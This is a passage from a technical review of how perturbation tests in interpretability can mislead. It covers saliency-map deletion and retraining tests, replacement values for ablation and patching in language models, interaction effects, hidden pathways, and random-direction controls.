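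A vanilla-gradient mask from the wrong image therefore causes more than half as much loss as one from the right image. The specific effect, F − Fˢ, is about 5.8 for the vanilla gradient, about 8.1 for Integrated Gradients, and at least 11.2 for SmoothGrad. The methods stay in the same order, but the vanilla gradient's score is less than half its raw value, even though artifacts account for little of it.

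### Whether artifacts depend on the image

The estimate relies on the assumption that a mask causes equal artifacts on its own image and on another image. Brocki and Chung defend this assumption by contrasting their masks with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, by optimization, to make a network fail. They argue that masks, unlike these alterations, are not tailored to one image.

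Gradient-based masks, however, are partly tailored to the image. The vanilla gradient ranks pixels by how strongly the output responds to them in that image, so masking the top pixels selects places where the network is sensitive, whether or not they contain meaningful evidence. A mask borrowed from another image loses this alignment. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023), a later paper on training with masked images, cites an argument that some saliency methods do well in deletion tests because they trigger artifacts strongly, which would contradict Brocki and Chung's earlier assumption.

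The size of the perturbation may also differ between the correct and shifted masks. Blurring changes fur or foliage a lot but barely changes a clear sky. If a map concentrates on a textured object, the correct mask changes the image more than a shifted mask that falls partly on a plain background. Both problems would make the artifacts from the correct masks larger than the estimate. Measuring the average change in pixel values under both kinds of mask would at least test for the second problem.

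The table shows how large the error would have to be to make the ranking uncertain. The intervals for Integrated Gradients and the vanilla gradient are only 0.6 apart, so their order would be uncertain if δ for Integrated Gradients rose from 1.6 to 2.2. SmoothGrad's lead over Integrated Gradients would hold until δ for SmoothGrad rose from 1.0 to 2.5. The vanilla gradient's lead over a random order is safer still, since δ for the vanilla gradient would have to rise from 1.7 to 4.5.

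### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that masked images differ from the network's training data, researchers can train a new network on masked images. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than deleting pixels at random. In ROAR's first results, many popular saliency methods did no better than random.

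The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognizes dogs by their ears and the map correctly marks the ears. A network retrained on images without the ears can learn to recognize dogs by their tails. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hsieh and colleagues add that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, and a network trained on masked images can learn to use it. ROAR also evaluates maps over a whole dataset, so it cannot test the explanation of a single prediction.

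*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identified a more specific cause of ROAR's odd results. Many saliency methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. These pixels may still be part of the object, and can score negative because, for example, they support a similar class more strongly. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negative pixels remain and the new network can learn from them. In the paper's small experiments on three datasets, with 90% of the pixels removed, all three tested methods again scored worse than random under ROAR.

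Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead and testing how well a network performs with only those. To stay close to the original network, the version that needs the least compute freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the final classification layer on 10% of the training data. It runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run a test that removes the pixels with the largest scores regardless of sign, and measure the area between the two tests' accuracy curves. A map that ranks pixels no better than chance should score about zero.

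On ResNet-50, the vanilla gradient scored 2.84, SmoothGrad 9.58 and Integrated Gradients 21.50. On Swin, a transformer-based image classifier, Integrated Gradients scored only 3.31, and its curves were nearly indistinguishable from the random ones. A combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored about 30 on both networks.

One argument for the new test is that its rankings on the small datasets match theory, which predicts that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad should beat the vanilla gradient. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Integrated Gradients measures each pixel against a reference image and the test uses the same reference to represent removed pixels, which may favor the method. Freezing the hidden layers also brings back some of the original problem, since those layers never adapt to masked images and only the final layer can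 compensate for their disturbed output.

### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy is to train the network on randomly masked inputs from the start, so that masked inputs later resemble its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal made an early and careful case for doing this with text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They rejected the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar input caused a drop. They argued that the cause is clear for one trained network, because the researcher replaced some features and the output changed, and that a network whose training had covered the masked input would be a different network.

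Their own objection was that importance scores can fail to reflect what the model learned from data, which is what people expect of an explanation. Suppose a language model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a researcher explains its predictions by replacing the word with a special mask token. The token never appeared in the training for this task, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. Every importance score is a comparison with that output, so the scores also depend largely on those weights and settings.

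Hase and colleagues therefore added a second copy of every training example, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Test accuracy on the original task fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points.

They also showed how easily a search can exploit unfamiliar inputs. Their random search tries randomly drawn sets of tokens and keeps the set whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sets it found lowered the confidence of normally trained models by 55.8 points on average, compared with 31.6 points for models trained on masked text. The search drew its sets without using any information about the models, so much of the drop in the normally trained ones probably came from deletions that happened to disrupt them.

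Several established methods did no better than random search. With a budget of 1,000 passes through the model per explanation, the only method that consistently beat it was a parallel local search introduced by Hase and colleagues, which starts from ten random sets and improves each by small changes. LIME, the best of the methods that score each token, lost to random search in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, on how well the selected tokens preserved the prediction when everything else was removed. Random search is a harder baseline to beat than a random order because it picks the best of many random sets, using the same score on which the methods are compared. A method can therefore lose to it and still be far better than an average random deletion.

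Brocki and Chung (2023) applied masked training to images by setting random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a set of food photographs. Some saliency methods' scores changed much more. On Food101, the area between the two deletion curves rose from 11.6 to 67.7 for Integrated Gradients with signed scores, but only from 31.2 to 31.3 for squared SmoothGrad, which has no negative scores. Squared SmoothGrad was the best method on the normal network, but it was far behind all three signed methods on the network with masked training.

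Masking pixels with negative scores also began to raise the score of the predicted class, as it should if those pixels count against that class. Brocki and Chung suggest that artifacts had hidden this effect in the normal network. They may be right, but the two networks have different weights, and masked training may have changed which pixels the network uses as well as how it reacts to masked pixels. DFKI's overview also warns that training with random masks may make the evaluation less faithful to the causes of the prediction. The remedy suits a developer who trains a network this way from the start and then deploys it, but it cannot test a map of a network that somebody else has already trained.

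### Choosing a less disruptive replacement

The remaining remedies leave the network alone and change what replaces the masked pixels. The simplest is to blur those pixels or interpolate them from their neighbors. The image looks more natural but keeps some of the original information, so the test underestimates what the pixels contributed. This leftover information can also make a test look better than it is. On ImageNet, Hsieh and colleagues found that interpolation ranked saliency methods more consistently across the two deletion orders than their own technique did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61. They caution that this consistency may reflect information that interpolation failed to remove.

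Their technique, adversarial information masking (AIM), replaces only the masked pixels, using values from an attacked copy of the image. They create this copy with a standard ten-step attack, in which each step alters the image slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The attack is just strong enough to reduce accuracy to about chance if the entire image is replaced.

Switching from black pixels to AIM lowered the random order's score from 0.763 to 0.527. Grad-CAM scored 0.724 with AIM, clearly different from the random order, whereas black pixels had shown no gap between them. Hsieh and colleagues also tested sound recordings and electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Across 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature, AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8.

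Which saliency method scored best also depended on the choice of replacement. In all six kinds of data, the best method under AIM was different from the best under interpolation and the best under zeros. The most extreme case was the plain gradient on audio spectrograms, which show the strength of each sound frequency over time. The gradient scored best under interpolation, with an area of 0.657 between the two curves, but under AIM it scored 0.003, about the same as a random order.

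Hsieh and colleagues treat a replacement as suspect if a random order produces a gap between the two deletion curves, but this check can miss heavy damage. It does expose some biases. Zeroing time windows in EEG, for example, gave a gap of 0.126, compared with 0.003 for AIM. But a random order in reverse is still random, so any damage that both orders share cancels out. Black pixels on images passed the check with a gap of −0.001, even though they did heavy damage. The score of the random order itself is more informative.

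AIM also shifts the test from importance to vulnerability. It chooses replacement values that worsen the network's prediction, so a large drop shows that the selected pixels are a good place to attack. The original content may remain clearly visible, and the test does not establish how much the network relied on it. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method on data where the relevant features are known.

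Generative infilling comes closest to producing natural images. Zhu and colleagues keep the pixels that a map ranks highest and redraw the rest with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images step by step. They object that the generator in earlier infilling methods may redraw the object that the test was supposed to remove. To counter this, their method uses the gradient of the network under test to move the new pixels away from the predicted class at each step, starting after about 5% of the steps, when the image has begun to look realistic.

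They applied this to 1,000 ImageNet images, two networks and eleven saliency methods, and checked the altered images with a detector for out-of-distribution inputs. A score of 0.5 means the detector cannot distinguish altered images from ordinary ones, and 1 means it always can. For ResNet-50, the score was 0.897 with ordinary insertion and deletion and 0.686 with infilling. With infilling, confidence also fell more steadily as pixels were removed. On a scale where 1 means every step lowers confidence, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69.

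With a score of 0.686, the detector can still often detect the difference. A wrong ranking can also produce steadier curves. None of the eleven rankings was random, so the experiment does not show how far confidence would have fallen without a saliency map. The new pixels depend on what the generator learned from its own training images and on a correction that pushes them against the prediction, and this correction may cause part of any fall in confidence. Zhu and colleagues avoid the reverse test, which would keep only unimportant pixels, partly because the correction would then tend to act like an attack.

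Realistic replacements can be more disruptive than crude ones. Hase and colleagues removed random words from text and compared five ways of filling the gaps. The best method was either inserting a mask token or making the network ignore the position. Averaging over words suggested by a language model was regularly more than 10 accuracy points worse. This is probably because a plausible new word can change the meaning of a sentence, while a mask token only leaves a gap.

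### A reporting checklist

Since each remedy has its own weakness, readers need to know what a researcher did. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. It covers the model and the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the reference input, how an absent feature is represented, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the approximation budget with random seeds and uncertainty. It also includes a sanity check, such as whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomized, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

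Several items on the list relate to fragility. Researchers must disclose the replacement value and should mention unnatural inputs as a possible failure. They can measure faithfulness with ROAR, which includes a comparison with random deletion. But no item requires control perturbations, such as borrowed masks or random orders, and a single insertion or deletion score is enough to satisfy the faithfulness item.

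One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples of a complete report gives an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 but omits the score of a random order, although their diagram of the test includes a random order for comparison. Without that score, a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.74 is due to the map.

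## Ablation and patching: what the replacement value adds

Removing a component inside a network, like masking a pixel, means putting another value in its place, and that value can itself cause damage.

### Five replacement values

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "John", the name that appears only once. Researchers usually estimate how much a component contributes to this prediction by replacing its value in one of five ways.

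| Method | What it puts in | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Later layers that rely on the component's usual level of output, which may be far from zero |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many prompts | Later layers that respond to particular values, since an average of normal values may not be a normal value itself |
| Resample ablation | The component's value on another prompt, chosen at random | The agreement between components, since this one now carries facts about a different prompt |
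| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on an edited copy of the same prompt, for example with other names | The same agreement, but only for the facts that the edit changed |
| Optimal ablation | One constant, fitted to keep the model's outputs as close to normal as possible | Less than the other constants, though even the best one may carry some misleading information |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the current prompt. Every method in the table is total except counterfactual ablation, which uses the component's value on an edited prompt. The edited prompt shares most of its words with the original, so that value may still contain useful information about the original.

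### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the original value's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by whatever the new value conveys instead. The new value may lead later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the other components' values, producing a combination that never occurred in training.

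Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs, each with its own label, and a single component carries all the information about which input is present. Without that information, the classifier can at best give each label a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its normal output is log 2, or about 0.69. Patching in the component's value from the other input removes the same information, but it also makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the divergence is infinite.

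All total ablations remove everything the component conveyed about the prompt, so Li and Janson look for the one that adds the least spoofing. Let L(a) be the average divergence from the normal output, over all prompts in the task, when the constant a replaces the component. The optimal constant a* is the one with the smallest L. Resample ablation draws its replacement A at random without regard to the prompt, so its expected damage is the average of L(A) over the draws. An average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

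E[L(A)] ≥ L(a*)

The proof shows that the optimal constant gives a lower bound on the damage from any total ablation, including zero and mean ablation, where every draw gives the same value. The proof fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement value A then depends on the prompt. Li and Janson attribute any damage above the lower bound to spoofing. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean, so the true bound may be slightly lower than the one they report.

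They measured the damage for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

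For the median component, spoofing (the reaction to the replacement value) thus accounts for about 89% of the effect under zero ablation, 82% under resampling and 67% under mean ablation.

The damage from counterfactual ablation is close to the optimal damage for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap. These are probably the components that carry the names, since the edited prompt supplies other names, which point the model to a wrong answer.

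Reducing spoofing does not remove fragility, because prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can still inflate the average L. Optimal ablation also uses no control perturbations, so its score remains a raw effect.

### The repair objection

Gradient descent chooses the optimal constant to keep the model's output normal. A skeptic can object that a small effect may only mean fitting the constant has repaired some of the damage, in which case the method understates importance.

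A constant cannot restore information about a particular prompt, because it is the same for every prompt. Li and Janson studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by replacing the words that named the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a constant fitted on 60% of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, this lowered the probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%. Adding random noise to the same words, an older method, lowered it only to 12.3%, because noise leaves traces of the subject. The constant removed more information about the subject, although Li and Janson had chosen it to help the model recover the answer once one internal component was restored.

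The objection is stronger for the part of a component's output that never changes. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt, the optimal constant is that vector and the measured effect is zero, even if zeroing the head would ruin the output. Li and Janson accept this result because they define importance by the information a component provides about the input, but an engineer who wants to delete the head needs a different measure.

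Guo and colleagues show how much the two questions can differ by comparing zero ablation with a swap, which replaces a component's output with its value from a prompt of similar difficulty. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. When they replaced the first MLP's output at the last token with its value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, the average squared effect of swapping this MLP was 2.31 times that of zeroing it. Among 24 attention and MLP blocks, it ranked first by their method but ninth by zero ablation. Zeroing the late MLPs did about as much damage as swapping them, or more.

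In Li and Janson's terms, much of the swap's effect is spoofing, but it is informative here because a foreign value that does more harm than no value suggests that the later layers use this component's content. Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common. The normalized squared effect was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed, 0.172 when only the relation differed and 0.081 when only the subject differed. The first MLP therefore seems to carry mainly the relation, such as "is owned by". If any foreign vector disturbed the model equally, the three figures should have been similar. However, prompts with the same relation may also produce more similar vectors, and a smaller perturbation would explain part of the drop.

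Compensation by other components can also make a component look less important than it is. After an ablation, later components often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines self-repair in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured what later units contributed at each step. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. This opposition was present before the ablation, so removing the main signal removed it too.

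Suppose a neuron adds 2 logits to the margin and later units normally cancel a quarter of whatever it adds. Removing the neuron then lowers the margin by only 1.5 logits. This correctly measures the effect of removing the neuron but understates what the neuron supplied. Any ablation that removes the signal has this problem, whether or not the researcher fitted the replacement value.

Repair by fitting is a more serious possibility in tests of whole circuits, where the researcher fits constants for many components at once. Li and Janson tested circuits for the indirect-object task that kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Divergence from the full model was 32% lower with fitted constants than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behavior than researchers had thought,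 but successful repair would also lower the divergence. Fitting constants for random circuits of the same size would show how much the fitting restores by itself.

Their better evidence comes from a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. With fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-made one. With the older methods, a computer search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-made one and had divergences 84% to 85% lower. If the hand-made circuit contains the main components, something other than missing components must raise its divergence under the older methods, and spoofing is a plausible candidate.

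A small effect under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that a component conveys little of the prompt-specific information the task requires, but poor evidence that the model could do without the component's output.

### Circuits that change with the ablation method

The hand-made circuit for the indirect-object task consists of 26 attention heads, and its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much this figure depends on the ablation method. The original test replaced every head's output with a mean, except for the circuit's heads at the token positions where the circuit was supposed to use them.

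Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the correct name is larger than the full model's. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for connections. The original paper averaged the logit differences before computing the percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score.

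The scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average hides. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points. Extreme percentages are likely when the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero. The circuit may still match the model on average, but this is partly because very high scores on some prompts offset very low scores on others.

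To find out whether one method is right, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers with known algorithms, compiled from written code by a program called Tracr. One of them calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention head uses a direct connection from the input only to learn each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this position information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with position information from another input, which is identical because the third token is third in every input, so the connection appears unnecessary.

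Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three search algorithms that used resampling, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. The zero-ablation circuit for calculating the share of x's includes how the model determines position, while the resampling circuit takes position for granted. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

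*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still tests its circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges the main objections: the mean can push the model out of distribution, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model needs. Causal scrubbing, a stricter alternative, replaces values with those from other inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. In early results, even one of its conditions was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test. The paper argues that using the weaker test loses little, but describes its circuits as "by no means maximally faithful".

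*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests a range of replacements instead of one. Like stochastic parameter decomposition, its method splits a model's weights into parts and marks some as unimportant for a given input. Removing any combination of these unimportant parts, each fully or partly, should not substantially change the output. Testing every combination would take far too many runs, so the method samples them, partly by drawing the removal amounts at random. This rules out explanations that work only under one particular ablation, such as one that marks two parts as unimportant when they cancel each other and can only be removed together.

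### Interactions with the rest of the network

Patching one component changes only that component at first, but its effect depends on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, calculate how much of a patching effect comes from this dependence. Write Y(p, v) for the readout when the network runs on prompt p while the component has its value from prompt v. With 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one, four runs give

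noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Noising and denoising change the component by the same amount. If the component acted independently of everything else, the two effects would be equal and the interaction would be zero.

In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the correct name to the output. Its denoising effect on the indirect-object task was 2.575 logits, the largest of all 144 heads, but its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked 12th. The interaction was −2.281, so adding the head's clean value helps much more when the rest of the model has no clean information than when it is already working normally. Heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. Their denoising effects are close to zero because the corrupted prompt, which has three different names, gives later heads nothing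 to combine with their output. Ranking by denoising would miss these heads, and ranking by noising undervalues some of the heads that copy names.

For a smooth readout, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted values. δ_B is the corresponding difference in everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component, and H̄ is the average Hessian over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore disappears if either difference is zero, or if the later layers are linear in this region. Otherwise its upper limit grows in proportion to the distance between the clean and patched values. When the researchers moved six heads gradually from one value to the other, the measured interactions grew roughly in a straight line too.

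The choice of corrupted prompt sets these distances, so it can determine which components look important. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising effects was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. With three new names, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task about years in GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10. Compiled Tracr models rarely show this problem. In 99 of 129 programs, every interaction was practically zero, so a method that works perfectly on such models may still fail on a trained one.

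Because components interact, their separate effects also do not add up to their combined effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact. Once the circuit was ablated, they shifted the logits toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the difference by 1.08.

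### Why the effect depends on the moment

For a small change δ_M, the first-order formula gives a noising effect of about g₁·δ_M and a denoising effect of about g₀·δ_M, where g₁ and g₀ are the gradients in the clean and corrupted runs. The interaction is approximately (g₁ − g₀)·δ_M. The component changes by the same vector in both runs, but the rest of the network changes how strongly the output responds to that vector. A patching effect therefore describes a component in a particular context, since the gradient, and usually δ_M and δ_B, differ between prompts and token positions.

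Control perturbations in the same run as the patch share its context, so they cannot show how the tested component would behave in a different one. To test that, the experimenter has to repeat both the patch and the controls in the new context.

Zero and mean ablation add another source of variation, because they change the component by different amounts on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues express the change as a dose, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the value for "false". On the false statement the dose is +2, which exaggerates the existing signal. The same ablation would push the verdict towards "false" in both cases, so it would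 look harmful on the true statement and helpful on the false one.

Doses make such experiments easier to compare. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The lines predicted the responses at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The responses leveled off beyond −1. The method requires a matching prompt with the opposite answer, which many tasks lack.

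### States the model never produces

A replacement value can be normal by itself and still create an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that all normal states lie in a disk of radius r centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disk. They prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce such abnormal states for nearly any shape of distribution. They also measured these departures for three common techniques: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction or subspace so that swapping values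 along it between prompts changes the answer in the intended way.

Nearly any intervention on an internal component creates an unusual state, as Li and Janson point out, because the values in a network almost completely determine one another. Such a state need not be a problem. Grant and colleagues call the divergence from normal states harmless if the later layers' output doesn't depend on it, at least for claims about what those layers compute as a whole. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the intervention.

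Their worked example has three units whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative. The four normal states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The third unit adds the first two coordinates and subtracts the other two, which gives zero or less for every normal state, so it is never active on them. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally identify class A remain at zero, but the third now outputs 0.5, which makes the score positive and the classification A.

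The researcher who sees the expected answer may conclude that the added vector activates the network's normal mechanism for A, when the answer came entirely from a unit that no normal input activates. The intervention can also have effects that go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the example, a separate context value normally has to exceed 1 before the network chooses a third class, C, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. Tests that kept the context value below 0.75 would not reveal this.

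Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by penalizing them when training the alignment search. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without lowering accuracy. They had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they warn that shrinking a departure does not guarantee that it avoids hidden pathways.

### A test with planted pathways

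Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by adding hidden pathways to real language models, so they would know which interventions used those pathways. They worked with GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after a subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a noun such as "king".

Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later MLP's input, and only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold higher than the largest value on any of their test prompts, so the units stayed silent and the model's answers did not change. An intervention could still push the state over the threshold. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions, each once with the pathways on and once with them off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong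 mechanism.

A patched value's distance from normal values at the intervention site is an obvious but, in Liu and Chen's tests, unreliable sign that the patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They measured how well several such distances separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the nearest normal state and the distance from a local approximation of the normal states both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and neither scored above 0.62 on any task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were typically closer to normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the natural mechanism often requires a larger one. Two more elaborate distance-based measures did better in some cases but were inconsistent.

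Their own test examines the later layers instead. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in normal runs that give a particular answer. After an intervention produces that answer, they run the network again and force every later neuron to stay within its recorded range. The score is the part of the decision margin that disappears, divided by the typical margin in normal runs, so unusual activity that doesn't affect the answer scores zero.

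This test separated the two kinds of success with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. The test is designed to detect nearly this, and Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check. For the harder version, they spread the pathway's effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so that only the combination was abnormal. On the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

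Moving the later activity onto a local approximation of normal states before applying the ranges raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task, the score reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. No test in the study can reliably detect a pathway that uses normal neuron values in an abnormal combination.

Interventions chosen by training were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathway was visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mostly on it. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity in the later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Optimal ablation may have the same problem, since gradient descent also chooses its constants. The risk is probably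 smaller because a single constant cannot carry a different answer for each prompt, but Liu and Chen did not test this.

They also applied the range test to the original models, without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if it lost more than one typical normal margin. For ordinary patches, differences between class averages, and standard alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia were suspicious, and none in Qwen2.5-7B were.

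The results differed when the search had to avoid the main directions of variation and the direction that the standard search had found. When the search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the largest direction of variation and the standard search's direction, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task were suspicious. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but had been driven outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates and cannot confirm that the answers came from an unnatural mechanism, because forcing neurons back into range can disturb the later layers and exaggerate the loss.

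The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia mean that ordinary patches in those two models seldom depend on neurons outside their normal range. The patches could still often depend on abnormal combinations of normal values, which the test rarely detects. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used abnormal combinations.

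## Random directions of matched size as controls

A common control for patching, steering and other internal perturbations is to push the same activation equally far in a random direction. For the Colosseum patch, an experimenter would measure how far the patch moved the layer 20 value, then move the original value the same distance in directions unrelated to landmarks. If the score for "Rome" fell just as much, the drop caused by the patch would not be evidence that the landmark mattered.

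The experimenter draws a control for an activation with n entries by picking n independent numbers from a normal distribution and scaling the resulting vector to the length of the tested perturbation. The vector is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used this control when they steered Qwen3-4B towards or away from declining to answer. Their steering direction was the average activation on questions the model should decline, minus the average on nearly identical questions it should answer. They scaled it to unit length, multiplied it by up to 32 and added it to or subtracted it from the activations. Doing this in the middle layers changed how often the model declined. Random unit vectors with the same multipliers had no clear systematic effect, although Itai and colleagues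 ran these controls only once and the steering directions three times.

The result makes it unlikely that an arbitrary perturbation of this size would make the model decline. But an isotropic vector is a weak control because it hardly resembles the differences between real activations.

### Why equal length is a weak match

Activations on real text vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others. An isotropic random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, so most of its length lies along those where real activations barely vary. The later layers were trained on real activations and may respond only weakly to changes in these directions.

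The covariance matrix Σ describes how much activations vary in each direction. An experimenter can draw random vectors with this covariance and scale them to the same length as the tested perturbation. For small perturbations, the first-order formula then gives

average squared effect, covariance-matched ÷ average squared effect, isotropic ≈ n gᵀΣg / (|g|² tr Σ)

where g is the gradient and tr Σ is the total variance over all n directions. The right-hand side is the variance of real activations along the gradient, divided by their average variance per direction. It exceeds 1 whenever the output is most sensitive in directions where real activations vary more than average.

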